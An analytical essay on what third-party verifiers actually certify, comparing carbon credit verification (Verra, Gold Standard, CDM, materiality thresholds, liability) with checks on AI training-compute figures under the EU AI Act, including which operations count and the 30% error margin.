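# Procedural conformity and ground truth in third-party verification: carbon credits and AI training compute

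## What verification certifies

In third-party verification, an independent firm checks a claim that one party makes to others who cannot easily check it themselves. Auditing company accounts is a familiar example. Carbon markets have relied on third-party verification from the start, and it is now a candidate for checking how much computation AI developers use to train their models.

A verifier who signs off on a number can be certifying procedural conformity, which means that someone did what an approved method or rule prescribes, or that the number matches the ground truth, the actual value of the quantity regardless of the method used to estimate it. A number can easily meet the first standard without meeting the second. If a bathroom scale reads five kilos light, someone who follows the manual exactly will still get a false weight, and an inspector who checks only whether they followed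 the manual will pass the result.

### Carbon credits and the parties behind them

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project kept out of the atmosphere or took out of it. Companies buy credits to set against their own emissions. The Integrity Council's *Definitions* (2024), a glossary from a body that assesses carbon programmes, gives the calculation, which for a project that cuts emissions comes to this:

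credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Leakage means emissions that the project pushes somewhere else, as when loggers shut out of one forest move to another. The baseline is an estimate of the emissions that would have occurred without the project. If a project pays guards to protect a forest, a satellite can show that the trees are still standing, but not how many would have fallen without the guards, and the number of credits depends on that estimate.

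Besides the buyer, three parties matter in the carbon market. Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describe them in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast episode *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*. The developer runs the project and sells the credits. The registry sets the programme's rules and issues the credits; Verra, a US non-profit, is the largest in the voluntary market. Verra uses "registry" only for its database of projects and credits, but people in the market also use it for the organisation. The verifier, which carbon programmes call a validation and verification body (VVB), is an accredited firm that the developer chooses and pays to check its claims.

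The registry also approves methodologies, the documents that prescribe how each type of project must calculate its reductions. According to *VCS Program Definitions* (2025), the glossary of Verra's Verified Carbon Standard programme, a methodology covers how to set the project's boundary, choose a baseline, carry out monitoring and do the calculations. It also covers how to test for additionality, meaning whether the project would have gone ahead without income from credits.

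A project moves through Verra's system in roughly this order. The developer writes a project description, applying a methodology and setting out a baseline. A verifier validates the description and Verra registers the project. The developer then runs the project, collects data for months or years, and claims a number of tonnes in a monitoring report. A verifier verifies the claim, Verra reviews the documents, and credits appear in the developer's account. Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025) also lets a developer have validation and verification done together.

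At validation, the verifier reviews the project's design, checking whether the project conforms to the rules and whether the assumptions behind its predicted results are reasonable. Verification recurs through the life of the project, and each time the verifier uses historical data to check what happened over a stated period. The verifier examines the baseline mainly at validation. Later verifications can rely on that baseline until it is due for reassessment, however carefully the verifier measures the trees in the meantime.

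A verifier's signature could mean that a claim is correct or that it conforms to the rules. Verra defines verification as a test of whether the claim is "materially correct and conforms to specified requirements", which seems to cover both. "Materially" allows for errors too small to matter, and the materiality threshold is the size of misstatement above which the verifier must refuse a clean opinion. The Integrity Council defines both validation and verification as evaluation against the programme's own provisions, without mentioning correctness separately.

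Verra's other documents also suggest that correctness means having followed the methodology. In the *VCS Program Guide*, Verra promises that the reductions behind every credit are "robustly quantified", which it explains as quantified in conformance to the programme's rules and methodologies, guided by the programme's principles. Before it issues credits, Verra may also carry out what it calls an accuracy review, to assess conformance to the rules. If correctness does mean this, the two halves of the definition of verification mean much the same thing.

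Buyers hear that verification establishes more than compliance with a methodology. Verra tells the public that validation, verification and its own review confirm that each credit represents a reduction or removal that is additional, durable and robustly quantified. Giles told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that auditors describe their job as checking compliance with the methodology, while registries, developers and many others tell buyers that auditors ensure the credits are real. She saw a grey zone, because Verra has lately criticised auditors for failing to catch problems outside a methodology's requirements. A buyer can therefore be wrong about what a verifier established even when the verifier has done the job as it understands it.

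### Training compute

Training a large AI model means running huge numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips to adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. These are counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that the applicable rule counts towards training a model.

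Lawmakers care about this total as a proxy for what a model can do, which is harder to measure. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) analyse cumulative compute as such a proxy in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the regulator if its model crosses a compute threshold. A developer can roughly estimate a training run's compute when it reserves the chips, before there is a model to test. The report therefore discusses a proposal to require notification when the developer commits resources, before training begins.

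Training compute can be a misleading proxy for ability, because two models trained with the same amount may differ a good deal, and even a perfect count of FLOP would not reveal the difference. Whoever chose the threshold is responsible for that problem. For an auditor of training compute, the ground truth is the number of operations, and the auditor checks whether the developer reported it correctly.

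Developers usually estimate that number in one of two ways. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves. An architecture-based estimate, which Erben and colleagues call parameter-based, starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Erben and colleagues also point to a need for standardised methodologies, which seems sensible because regulators cannot compare figures that every developer calculates differently. But a standard method also makes a pure conformity audit possible, in which the auditor confirms that the developer used the method and does not check whether the estimate is accurate.

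### Three ways for a figure to be wrong

Whether that would matter depends on why a reported figure differs from the ground truth. There are three possible reasons.

Application error comes from following the method incorrectly, such as by using the wrong equation, skipping a required deduction or making an arithmetic mistake. Input error comes from false or mistaken data, such as when a field team mismeasures the trees or a developer invents a survey. Method error is the error that remains when people follow the method correctly and the data are accurate.

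Forest projects show how method error can arise. Some use past and current rates of clearing in a reference region to predict how much of their own forest would have been cleared without the project. A developer can choose a region that the methodology permits, measure its clearing correctly, and still predict the loss of trees that nobody was going to cut.

A hypothetical project illustrates the size of each of the three errors. The developer reports 100 credits. The method would give 95 if applied correctly to the reported data, and 70 if applied correctly to true data. The project actually saved 30 tonnes.

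| Figure (invented) | Credits | Error between this figure and the one above |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer reported | 100 | |
| Method applied correctly to the reported data | 95 | Application error: 5 |
| Method applied correctly to true data | 70 | Input error: 25 |
| Ground truth | 30 | Method error: 40 |

The errors add up to the whole overstatement of 70. A verifier who checks the calculation perfectly removes 5 and certifies 95 credits, more than three times the truth. A verifier who checks both the calculation and the data perfectly removes 30 and certifies 70, which is still more than double. No amount of further diligence of the same kind will bring the figure down to 30. (Someone who corrected the data before the arithmetic might divide those 30 credits a little differently between application and input error. The method error would stay at 40.)

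A conformity audit is a direct test for application error. The verifier has the methodology and the developer's workings, and can redo the sums.

Verification can detect input errors only when the verifier's evidence reveals them. A desk review can catch some of these errors. Verra's *VCS Standard* (2025), the programme's main rulebook, gives the example of a developer who takes a default value from the scientific literature that is not valid for the project's climatic zone. The verifier should raise this as a breach of the principle that figures be accurate and conservative. Other errors are much harder to detect because the developer supplies both the monitoring report and the supporting documents, and some projects are in very remote places. If the field records contain the same false data as the report, comparing the two will not reveal the error.

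Verification doesn't catch errors in the method, because the audit uses the method as its standard. One defence of this arrangement is that experts vet the method once and verifiers then apply it many times. Verra says that verifiers assess its methodologies for conformity with programme requirements and with best practice in the sector. But this is another conformity check, and it would catch errors in the method only if someone also compared the method's results with the truth. Even a method that is right on average could still be badly wrong for a particular forest.

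The distinction between method error and application error is less clear than the table suggests, because many methodologies leave room for judgement. Suppose that a methodology permits several reference regions and the developer picks the one that yields the most credits. The developer has followed the method on true data, so the excess counts as method error, and a verifier who checks only whether the choice was allowed will accept it. Giles told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that, according to researchers, most of the failed projects went wrong in this way, with developers routinely making the assumptions that produced the most credits. Verra's *VCS Standard* requires developers to justify their choice of baseline scenario and to select assumptions that help prevent overestimates. A strict verifier could treat a choice made to maximise credits as a breach of that rule, which would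 turn part of the method error into application error and bring it within the audit. The wording of the rule does not show how often verifiers do this.

Errors in the method and the data can also offset each other. Suppose, in another invented example, that the true figure is 30 credits. A cautious method would give 20 on accurate data, but the developer's inflated data raise the reported figure to 30. A verifier who corrects the data moves the figure from 30 to 20, away from the truth. This does not justify tolerating bad data, but a successful conformity audit does not always make the reported figure more accurate.

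The same distinction applies to compute. A false count of chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) is an input error. Omitting a training phase that the rule requires the developer to count is an application error, which an auditor with the full records can catch. If the developer also withholds that phase's records, the omission becomes an input error and is harder to find. A method error occurs when the approved formula misses operations that the rule covers. Erben and colleagues note that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures, and a formula written for simple models could plausibly be inaccurate for them.

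But a carbon developer gains from a high figure, while an AI developer near a threshold gains from a low one. For example, if the threshold were 100 units and a developer reported 80, adding the omitted phase might bring the figure to 88, and correcting the chip-hours might bring it to 95. If the chips actually performed 105, a perfect check of calculation and data would still leave the model under the threshold and its developer free of the duty, even though the remaining method error is less than a tenth of the total.

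The main difference between the two settings is that a carbon reduction depends on a baseline nobody can observe, while computation is a physical event that leaves records. The Integrity Council defines the baseline scenario as an outcome "predicted or assumed to occur" without the incentive of the credits, and Giles told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that no one can take a sample to find out how much carbon a project saved. Researchers could therefore only estimate the 30 in the carbon example, and a verifier who wanted to remove the method error would need a better estimate. In a training run, particular chips ran for particular hours and drew electricity, and instruments could in principle have recorded the number of operations they performed. That number may still be hard to obtain, since the developer holds most of the records and may not declare a run at all; Erben and colleagues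 discuss whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large compute clusters among the possible remedies. But an auditor of compute who checks only conformity does so because they lack access, tools or a mandate, whereas a carbon verifier could not observe the baseline even with all three.

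## What carbon rules ask verifiers to check

An auditor's mandate is easier to inspect than its access or tools because it is written down. For carbon credits, the main texts are ISO 14064-3, an international standard for checking greenhouse gas claims, and the rules of three crediting programmes. The programmes are Verra's Verified Carbon Standard (VCS), the Gold Standard, and the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which governments set up under the Kyoto Protocol so that projects in developing countries could earn credits.

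### The four mandates

Under the 2019 edition of ISO 14064-3, verification means evaluating a statement about past data to determine whether it is materially correct and conforms to criteria. The criteria are the policies, procedures or requirements against which the verifier compares the statement. In a carbon programme, these are the programme's rules and the project's methodology. The verifier's opinion identifies the statement, the criteria and the level of assurance, and gives a conclusion. An earlier edition of Verra's programme guide described ISO 14064-3 as part of the core of the VCS.

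The level of assurance is the degree of confidence that the verifier's work supports. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and the verifier states positively that the claim is materially correct. Limited assurance takes less testing, and the verifier usually states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. The VCS and the CDM both require reasonable assurance. So does the smaller Ecosystem Restoration Standard (ERS), whose *Validation & Verification Procedure* has verifiers confirm the accuracy of reported data to that level. But a higher level of assurance only makes the verifier surer of the same conclusion. A verifier can be almost certain that a developer applied a methodology properly and still not know whether the methodology overestimates.

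Verra says that a verifier in the VCS confirms that the outcomes in the project documents "have been achieved and quantified according to the requirements" of the standard. The verifier has little room to dispute the methodology. Version 4.7 of the *VCS Standard* lets a project depart from its methodology only in monitoring or measurement, and only if the result stays conservative. The verifier assesses any such departure, but neither the verifier nor the developer can replace the baseline formula with a better one. Verra is phasing in Version 5, and most of the changes take effect on 1 January 2027, according to its *VCS Version 5 Overview of VCS Program Updates and Effective Dates*.

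Gold Standard comes closest to requiring that claims be true. Its *Validation/Verification Body Requirements* (2024) require the verifier to check that the project meets all rules and also "that all claims and any calculations are accurate". Read literally, that would cover a claim that the methodology had inflated. But the same document adds that the use of an approved methodology defines the level of rigour and confidence the assessment needs, which ties the assessment back to the methodology. Gold Standard cannot overturn a verifier's negative opinion, so a verifier could in principle block a claim that followed the methodology but that the verifier thought was inaccurate, at least until the developer found another verifier.

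The CDM's founding rules, which governments adopted in 2005, describe certification as a written assurance that the project achieved the reductions as verified. They also tell the verifier to determine the reductions that would not have occurred without the project, but to do so using calculation procedures consistent with the project's registered design. A CDM verifier who finds that a methodology doesn't fit a project can ask the CDM's Executive Board, which plays the registry's role, to clarify or revise the methodology or to approve a deviation, but the Board decides whether to do so.

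### How large an error matters

The materiality thresholds are strict, especially for larger projects. The VCS figures below come from Version 4.7 of the *VCS Standard*, and the CDM figures come from a decision governments made in Durban in 2011. Each threshold is a percentage of the reductions the developer claims.

| Programme and project size | Threshold | Example: yearly claim | Error allowed |
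|---|---|---|---|
| VCS, up to 300,000 tonnes a year | 5% | 200,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| VCS, above 300,000 tonnes | 1% | 400,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
| CDM, very small projects | 10% | 10,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| CDM, other small-scale projects | 5% | 40,000 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes |
| CDM, larger projects up to 300,000 tonnes | 2% | 200,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
| CDM, 300,000 to 500,000 tonnes | 1% | 400,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
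| CDM, 500,000 tonnes or more | 0.5% | 600,000 tonnes | 3,000 tonnes |

The Gold Standard deals with the matter in a separate rulebook, Gold Standard's *Validation and Verification Standard*.

A verifier's error threshold of half a percent makes sense only as a limit on the gap between the developer's figure and the figure that the methodology should have produced. A buyer might take it to mean that the tonnage itself is known to within half a percent, but that precision is very unlikely for a forest project, because nobody can observe the baseline.

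### Correct compared with what?

ISO's phrase "materially correct" could mean at least three things. In the invented project from earlier, the developer reported 100 credits. A verifier could compare that claim with 95, the result of applying the methodology properly to the developer's data; with 70, the result of applying it properly to true data; or with 30, what the project really saved.

The wording seems to rule out 95. A verifier must establish both that a claim is correct and that it conforms, and the second requirement would add little if "correct" meant only that the sums followed the methodology. ERS's *Validation and Verification Bodies* also lists the two separately, saying that verification determines whether statements "are correct and conform to the PDD", the project's design document.

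"Correct" doesn't have to mean 30, because it would still differ from "conforming" if it meant 70. A developer can follow every procedure but report false tree measurements, which makes the claim conforming but incorrect. A developer can also skip a compulsory survey and still arrive at the right number.

To find that a claim is off by more than the 5% threshold, a verifier needs a second figure to compare it with. The verifier can get one for the 70 by remeasuring a sample of trees and rerunning the formula. For the 30, there are only rival estimates of how much forest would have disappeared, and two honest estimates could easily differ by far more than 5%. None of the four mandates provides a way to choose between them. So whatever the drafters intended, 70 is about the most that a carbon verifier can routinely enforce, and in practice a definition that seems to concern the atmosphere is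 a check on data and method.

Unlike with carbon credits, the strict reading is possible for training compute, at least in principle. An auditor could compare a developer's figure with the approved formula's result on true data, or with a measured count of operations. If a compute rule used the carbon rules' phrase "materially correct" without specifying which comparison it meant, the auditor would have to choose, and the comparison with the formula is likely to be cheaper.

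### Whether the criteria are any good

Accountants have a broader duty. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, and ISAE 3410 adds rules for statements of greenhouse gas emissions. Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, the practitioner must determine whether the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A practitioner who later discovers that the criteria are unsuitable may have to qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one or withdraw.

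If a forest methodology lets developers choose among several reference regions, an accountant could object that its criteria are not neutral, because they leave room for bias, and not reliable, because two developers with identical forests would report different figures. A carbon verifier with the same doubts would normally check only whether the methodology permits the chosen region.

But the duty is weaker than it looks. Under ISAE 3000, criteria are reliable if different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results, so a method can be reliable and still be wrong. The standard also presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law or from a recognised expert body that followed a transparent process, unless something indicates otherwise. Verra could argue that its methodologies qualify, and a regulator's official formula for training compute almost certainly would. ISAE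 3410, the accountants' specialised greenhouse gas standard, doesn't cover hypothetical baselines, which are the hardest part of a carbon credit. It also excludes offset projects, except where a company deducts offsets in its own emissions statement.

Carbon verifiers do examine methods during validation, which ISO 14064-3 defines as evaluating whether the assumptions, limitations and methods behind a claim about the future are reasonable. Once a programme has approved a methodology, however, the validator instead checks whether it applies to the project and whether the developer has used it properly.

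The other is the approval of new methodologies. Verifiers assess these for Verra and for another crediting programme, ICR, which lists the task as one of the verifier's three roles (ICR 2023). For Verra, verifiers need accreditation in every sector the methodology covers. They judge the methodology against Verra's own requirements and the sector's "best practices". That phrase might allow them to consider scientific evidence that a type of baseline tends to be too high, but it might equally mean whatever other methodologies already do.

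Verifiers can notice weaknesses in a method even when they have no power to act on them. Javier Castro raised one with the UN body writing rules for the CDM's successor, on behalf of the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies (IAVVB), the verifiers' trade association. In *Call for public input A6.4-MEP002-A01*, Castro (2024) observed that financial tests of additionality have relied on figures from proposals rather than the costs projects actually incurred. If those figures are wrong, a project that would have been profitable anyway can appear to have needed income from credits. Castro asked for a change in the rules, which was sensible because a verifier applying the existing test would have had to accept the kind of figures it allowed.

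### Who answers for excess credits

On paper, the CDM had a severe penalty for verifiers whose reports led to excess credits. If the Executive Board suspended a verifier or withdrew its accreditation, and found significant deficiencies in one of its past reports, the Board could appoint a second verifier to review that report. If the second verifier found that the Board had issued too many credits, the first had to acquire and transfer an equal number of tonnes for cancellation within 30 days.

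The Board suspended verifiers, including two of the largest, DNV in 2008 and SGS in 2009, and reinstated both within months. But it appears that no verifier ever had to surrender credits under the rule. This is partly because the rule required a suspension, a significant deficiency and a finding of excess credits all at once. Even a strict Board could not easily have used the rule against method error, because a verifier who faithfully applied a generous methodology would have written a report with no deficiency.

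Verra's *Building on Strengths, Addressing Challenges* explains that the developer must compensate for excess credits by giving up credits it still holds or, if it has already sold them, by cancelling others. Verifiers who failed to detect the problem risk suspension.

### The verifiers' case and the reply to it

The argument over what verifiers are for became public in July 2025, when Giles and Coglianese published an editorial in *Science*, "Auditors can't save carbon offsets", supported by a longer report on 95 over-credited projects. IAVVB responded with a position paper. Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reported IAVVB's warning that mischaracterising auditors' work could undermine trust in a critical function.

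REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* quotes from the paper and reprints the reply by Coglianese and Giles. IAVVB accused the critics of "a misunderstanding of the VVB function within the system". It said that verifiers assess whether projects conform to methodologies and registry rules, and that the integrity of the credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". Verra's response, *Beyond the Headlines*, similarly described the auditor's job as "not to invent the rules" but to determine whether a project has credibly followed them. Verra argued that the rules themselves deal with uncertainty through conservative criteria, deductions for leakage and buffers against risk.

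Dividing the work this way has advantages. A verifier can check conformity with documents, site visits and arithmetic, and two competent firms applying the same methodology to the same evidence should arrive at roughly the same number. If each firm instead used its own estimate of how much forest would have disappeared without the project, the number of credits would depend on which firm the developer hired, and developers would look for the most generous one.

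It would also be unfair for a verifier to reject a registry-approved method for calculating credits after a project has started, because the developer may have spent years and a lot of money relying on that approval. And a registry that finds a fault in a methodology can correct it for every project that uses it, while a verifier can only refuse one claim at a time.

This argument strongly supports letting the registry decide on methods, but it gives much less support for telling buyers that a verifier has confirmed the result, as organizations in the market have often told them. The accounting firm EY writes that verification helps ensure that credits "represent real, additional and permanent emissions reductions". When Verra announced three newly approved verifiers, it explained that verifiers check conformity with its requirements and sector practice, then concluded that they are "critical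 for guaranteeing the integrity" of projects and credits. That conclusion follows only if the requirements themselves produce sound credits.

In the reply that REDD-Monitor reprints, Coglianese and Giles point out that the market's principal architects have described auditors as independently confirming that an activity achieves its claimed reductions, while the auditors' own association, IAVVB, disclaims responsibility for whether credits are real. IAVVB seems to be right about the auditors' formal role, at least for the VCS. The critics don't really contest that role, but they dispute the claims others have based on it.

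Coglianese and Giles also question whether the registry is well placed to take responsibility for the credits. Verra's fees rise with the number of credits claimed, so making it responsible would only shift the conflict of interest to the registry. They also doubt that conformity audits are objective enough to support the defence made of them. Developers choose and pay the verifiers, who still have to interpret evidence and may favour the client without realising it. According to Coglianese and Giles, IAVVB itself acknowledged "subjective bias" in auditors' work and called the practical obstacles to addressing it "unresolved". If so, comparability between firms has been only partly achieved.

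In defending its older forest projects, Verra concedes that the earlier methodologies needed updating, but objects that the critics' sources do not identify the verifiers' performance as a problem. Both statements could be true. This would be method error, in which verifiers competently check figures that are wrong because of the method.

### The Integrity Council's 2026 report

A working group of the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) considered verifiers' responsibilities from September 2025 to February 2026. ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026), published in July, describes verifiers' role as "mainly limited to assessing conformity against specified criteria and requirements". It acknowledges that the public expects a comprehensive judgement of a project's quality, which goes beyond that role. ICVCM's announcement of the report, *Strengthening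 high-integrity carbon markets*, likewise notes that people often believe verifiers have broader responsibilities than the rules give them.

The report presents the views of its participants, who did not all agree, not those of the Council. Verra, the Gold Standard, several verification firms and IAVVB took part. VCMI's *Strengthening VVB Capacities* (2026), a separate study of verifiers, lists Castro, one of the report's two facilitators, under both ICVCM and IAVVB. The report is therefore good evidence of how the industry understands the verifier's job, but weaker evidence that the job should stay as it is.

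Its ten recommendations would make verification more careful and more visible. Programmes would report on verifiers' performance, set expectations for how many auditor-days a job needs, tighten the rules on conflicts of interest and stop developers from changing verifiers while findings remain open. Rejections and negative opinions would go into a central database. The group also wants clearer limits on verifiers' responsibilities, so that they flag suspected fraud or human rights abuses but do not investigate them. It did not recommend that programmes pay verifiers directly, and observed that changing who pays them would not by itself resolve the risks to impartiality.

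ICVCM repeats an earlier working group's finding that the phrase "reasonable assurance" has caused confusion, because in finance it implies standardised audit processes, internal controls and testable evidence that carbon verification was not designed to match. Major audit firms remain cautious about giving such assurance over credits. The earlier group recommended that ICVCM move its requirements towards financial standards such as ISAE, with documented materiality thresholds and open treatment of uncertainty. The 2026 group did not explore the idea in depth.

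One recommendation would make verifiers share responsibility for severe over-issuance, possibly including restitution, but only where the excess is "unrelated to calculation methods set out in the methodology". This exemption is fair to verifiers, who did not write the methodology. Participants also worried that liability could far exceed the fee for a job and drive firms out of a small field; a 2025 count found about 80 approved verifiers across 14 programmes. But no recommendation assigns anyone the cost of over-issuance caused by errors in the methodology.

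The group comes closest to testing results when it recommends that programmes' oversight of verifiers include "checks on real-world conditions", alongside site visits and observed audits. Participants wanted oversight to look at actual performance as well as paperwork, since accreditation bodies assess a firm's systems and competence, not project outcomes. Such checks could expose a plantation that doesn't exist or stoves that nobody uses, but not a baseline that was too high. None of the ten recommendations is for a verifier or programme to compare credited tonnes with an independent estimate.

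## What AI laws ask developers to report and auditors to check

Carbon rules give a verifier both a number to check and a methodology to check it against. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes some developers report a figure for training compute but doesn't require an independent auditor to check it. Illinois will require independent audits but won't require developers to report their training compute.

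### The EU threshold and the duty to notify

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which can do a wide range of tasks, rank among the most advanced, and could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but has to supply the evidence.

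The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, according to its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates guidelines on the same subject to both 28 April and 18 July 2026. The July date looks like a mistake for July 2025, and the firm mentions no change to how developers estimate compute.

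A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate is below 10^25, the developer should keep monitoring the total for the rest of the model's life, since fine-tuning (later training for particular uses) can push it over the threshold.

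The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the developer reached it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission doesn't automatically receive an estimate of 9 × 10^24, even though a small error could mean the true total is over the threshold. Many of the estimates it does receive are so far above the threshold that their accuracy hardly matters. For example, a model reported at 8 × 10^25 would still be over the threshold if the true total were half that.

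The Commission can ask for such figures. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements these rules. But models released under open-source licences are exempt under certain conditions, unless they pose systemic risk. An open-source developer whose estimate is just under the threshold might therefore not have to notify the Commission or hand over the standard documentation. The Commission would have to use its general power to request information, and would first need some reason to look at that model.

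Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, evaluating models, requesting measures that can include a recall, and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the developer gains less by not notifying.

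These powers might let the Commission check a compute figure against the ground truth, but it isn't required to. In July 2026 it adopted detailed rules for evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access the developer's own employees have. This list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention records of training compute.

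The Commission also appoints any outside experts who carry out an evaluation, and considers whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. This makes them much more independent than carbon verifiers. But the AI Office doesn't seem to plan routine inspections. It has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those aren't enough, according to a summary of its guidance in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

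### Which operations count

To check a compute figure, an auditor first needs to know which operations it should include, because the guidelines allow developers to leave out many of the operations that chips perform. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and in particular any compute that directly updates its parameters. The guidelines give examples, and the Commission warns that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

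| Activity | Developers should count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates its parameters | Recomputing activations to save memory |
| Synthetic data | Generating data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible; failed experiments whose results the developer discards |
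| Other models | Training any model whose weights go into the new one | Training the parent model in distillation; training auxiliary models |
| Research and testing | | Exploratory research that helps only by teaching the researchers something; evaluations and red-teaming |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generates. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a parent model, which is often larger. Auxiliary models include reward models, which score the main model's answers during training. Red-teaming means looking for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave.

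Storing activations, the intermediate results of a calculation, takes a lot of memory, so developers sometimes delete them and calculate them again when needed. The chips then do the same work twice, though the developer only has to count it once. A perfect meter on every chip would therefore give a higher figure than the rule requires, and an auditor would have to subtract the repeated work. The guidelines simplify the count by treating every operation equally, however precise the numbers are.

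Other exclusions depend on why the developer ran the computation, which is harder to audit. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. But if it generates data in an experiment that fails, and discards the results, it need not count any of that compute. Suppose a developer spends 10^24 FLOP generating ten equal batches of maths solutions and trains on the best batch. It counts 10^24 FLOP if it treats the other nine as discarded samples, but only 10^23 if it treats them as failed experiments. The difference is 9% of the threshold.

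Chip logs would show that all ten batches ran, but neither the logs nor a measured count of operations would show whether the nine were experiments. The auditor would need research plans, messages or interviews, and might still find both descriptions plausible. The AI developer's choice between them resembles a forest developer's choice among several permitted reference regions.

The exclusion for distillation could make a bigger difference. A developer might train a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model to imitate it. The parent would be well above the threshold and the smaller model below it, even though much of the smaller model's ability comes from the parent's training. An auditor would find no error, because the developer would have counted exactly what the rule covers.

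### The 30% clause

The European Commission's guidelines give formulas for hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of compute, but developers may use any method, so long as the error is, "in the providers' best judgement", no more than 30% of the figure they report. (The Act calls developers "providers".) Developers should also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The EU's margin is much wider than the materiality thresholds for carbon credits, but it seems to be measured from the true figure, which is a better target than the result of a prescribed method. The clause therefore covers method error, at least on paper. If a developer knows that a formula misses a third of the operations, it can't defend the estimate by showing that it applied the formula correctly.

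The margin is a percentage of the reported estimate, so it is wider in one direction than the other when measured against the truth. If R is the reported figure and T is the true one, the estimate is accurate enough when

0.7 × R ≤ T ≤ 1.3 × R

The developer can then understate the true figure, T, by up to 23% (T ÷ 1.3) or overstate it by up to 43% (T ÷ 0.7). For example, it could report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.28 × 10^25 and still be within the margin.

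This leaves a gap between the guidelines and the Act. The Act's presumption depends on the amount of compute the developer actually used, with no margin of error. Under the guidelines, developers must notify if their estimated value meets the threshold, but not if only the upper end of the range does. So a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is over the legal threshold even if its developer estimated 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith, which is an acceptable estimate under the guidelines. The Commission has said that it will enforce the Act in line with the guidelines, so it would probably find it awkward to fine that developer. But the developer would have to notify if it later discovered the true total.

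None of this matters for most large models, because a 30% error cannot bring a model trained with 10^26 FLOP near the threshold. The clause matters most for true totals between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That band is narrow, but more developers will pass through it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that people expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A developer could also aim for the band. Carbon developers, by contrast, can earn money from every excess credit, however large the project.

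The Commission justifies the 30% margin by the difficulty of obtaining precise estimates, for example before training is complete. This is a good reason to be lenient about forecasts, but the clause allows the same margin after training, when the reason is weaker because the developer has the logs.

### What an auditor could sign

No auditor currently has to check compliance with this clause. If a law required one to, the auditor could offer at least three different opinions: that the developer documented its method, that its judgement was reasonable, or that the figure is within 30% of the truth. The same report could justify one of these opinions but not another. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the size of its model and the amount of training data. The true total is 1.4 × 10^25, because the developer left out the compute it used to generate unpublished synthetic data.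 That is above 1.17 × 10^25, the highest total that the 30% margin allows for a report of 9 × 10^24.

The auditor needs only the developer's file to sign a statement that the developer documented its method. The file should name the method, list the assumptions and discuss the uncertainties, and the auditor could also redo the arithmetic. This developer might pass easily, because its file could include all of these items and its sums could be correct without any mention of the synthetic data.

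To give an opinion on the developer's judgement, an auditor needs evidence of what the developer knew when it made the estimate. This would include the plans for the run, the chip reservations, any earlier estimates and the alternatives the developer rejected. In this case, a lot depends on whether the people who made the estimate knew about the synthetic data. If another team had generated it and never told them, the estimate was sincere, though the auditor might reasonably object that they should have asked. The developer could reply that the guidelines call for its best judgement and don't include the word "reasonable".

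A reasonable estimate can later turn out to be wrong. For example, a developer might estimate the compute for a two-month training run and then decide to train for three months, which would make the original figure much too low. The developer would still have to track the new total and notify if it crossed the threshold.

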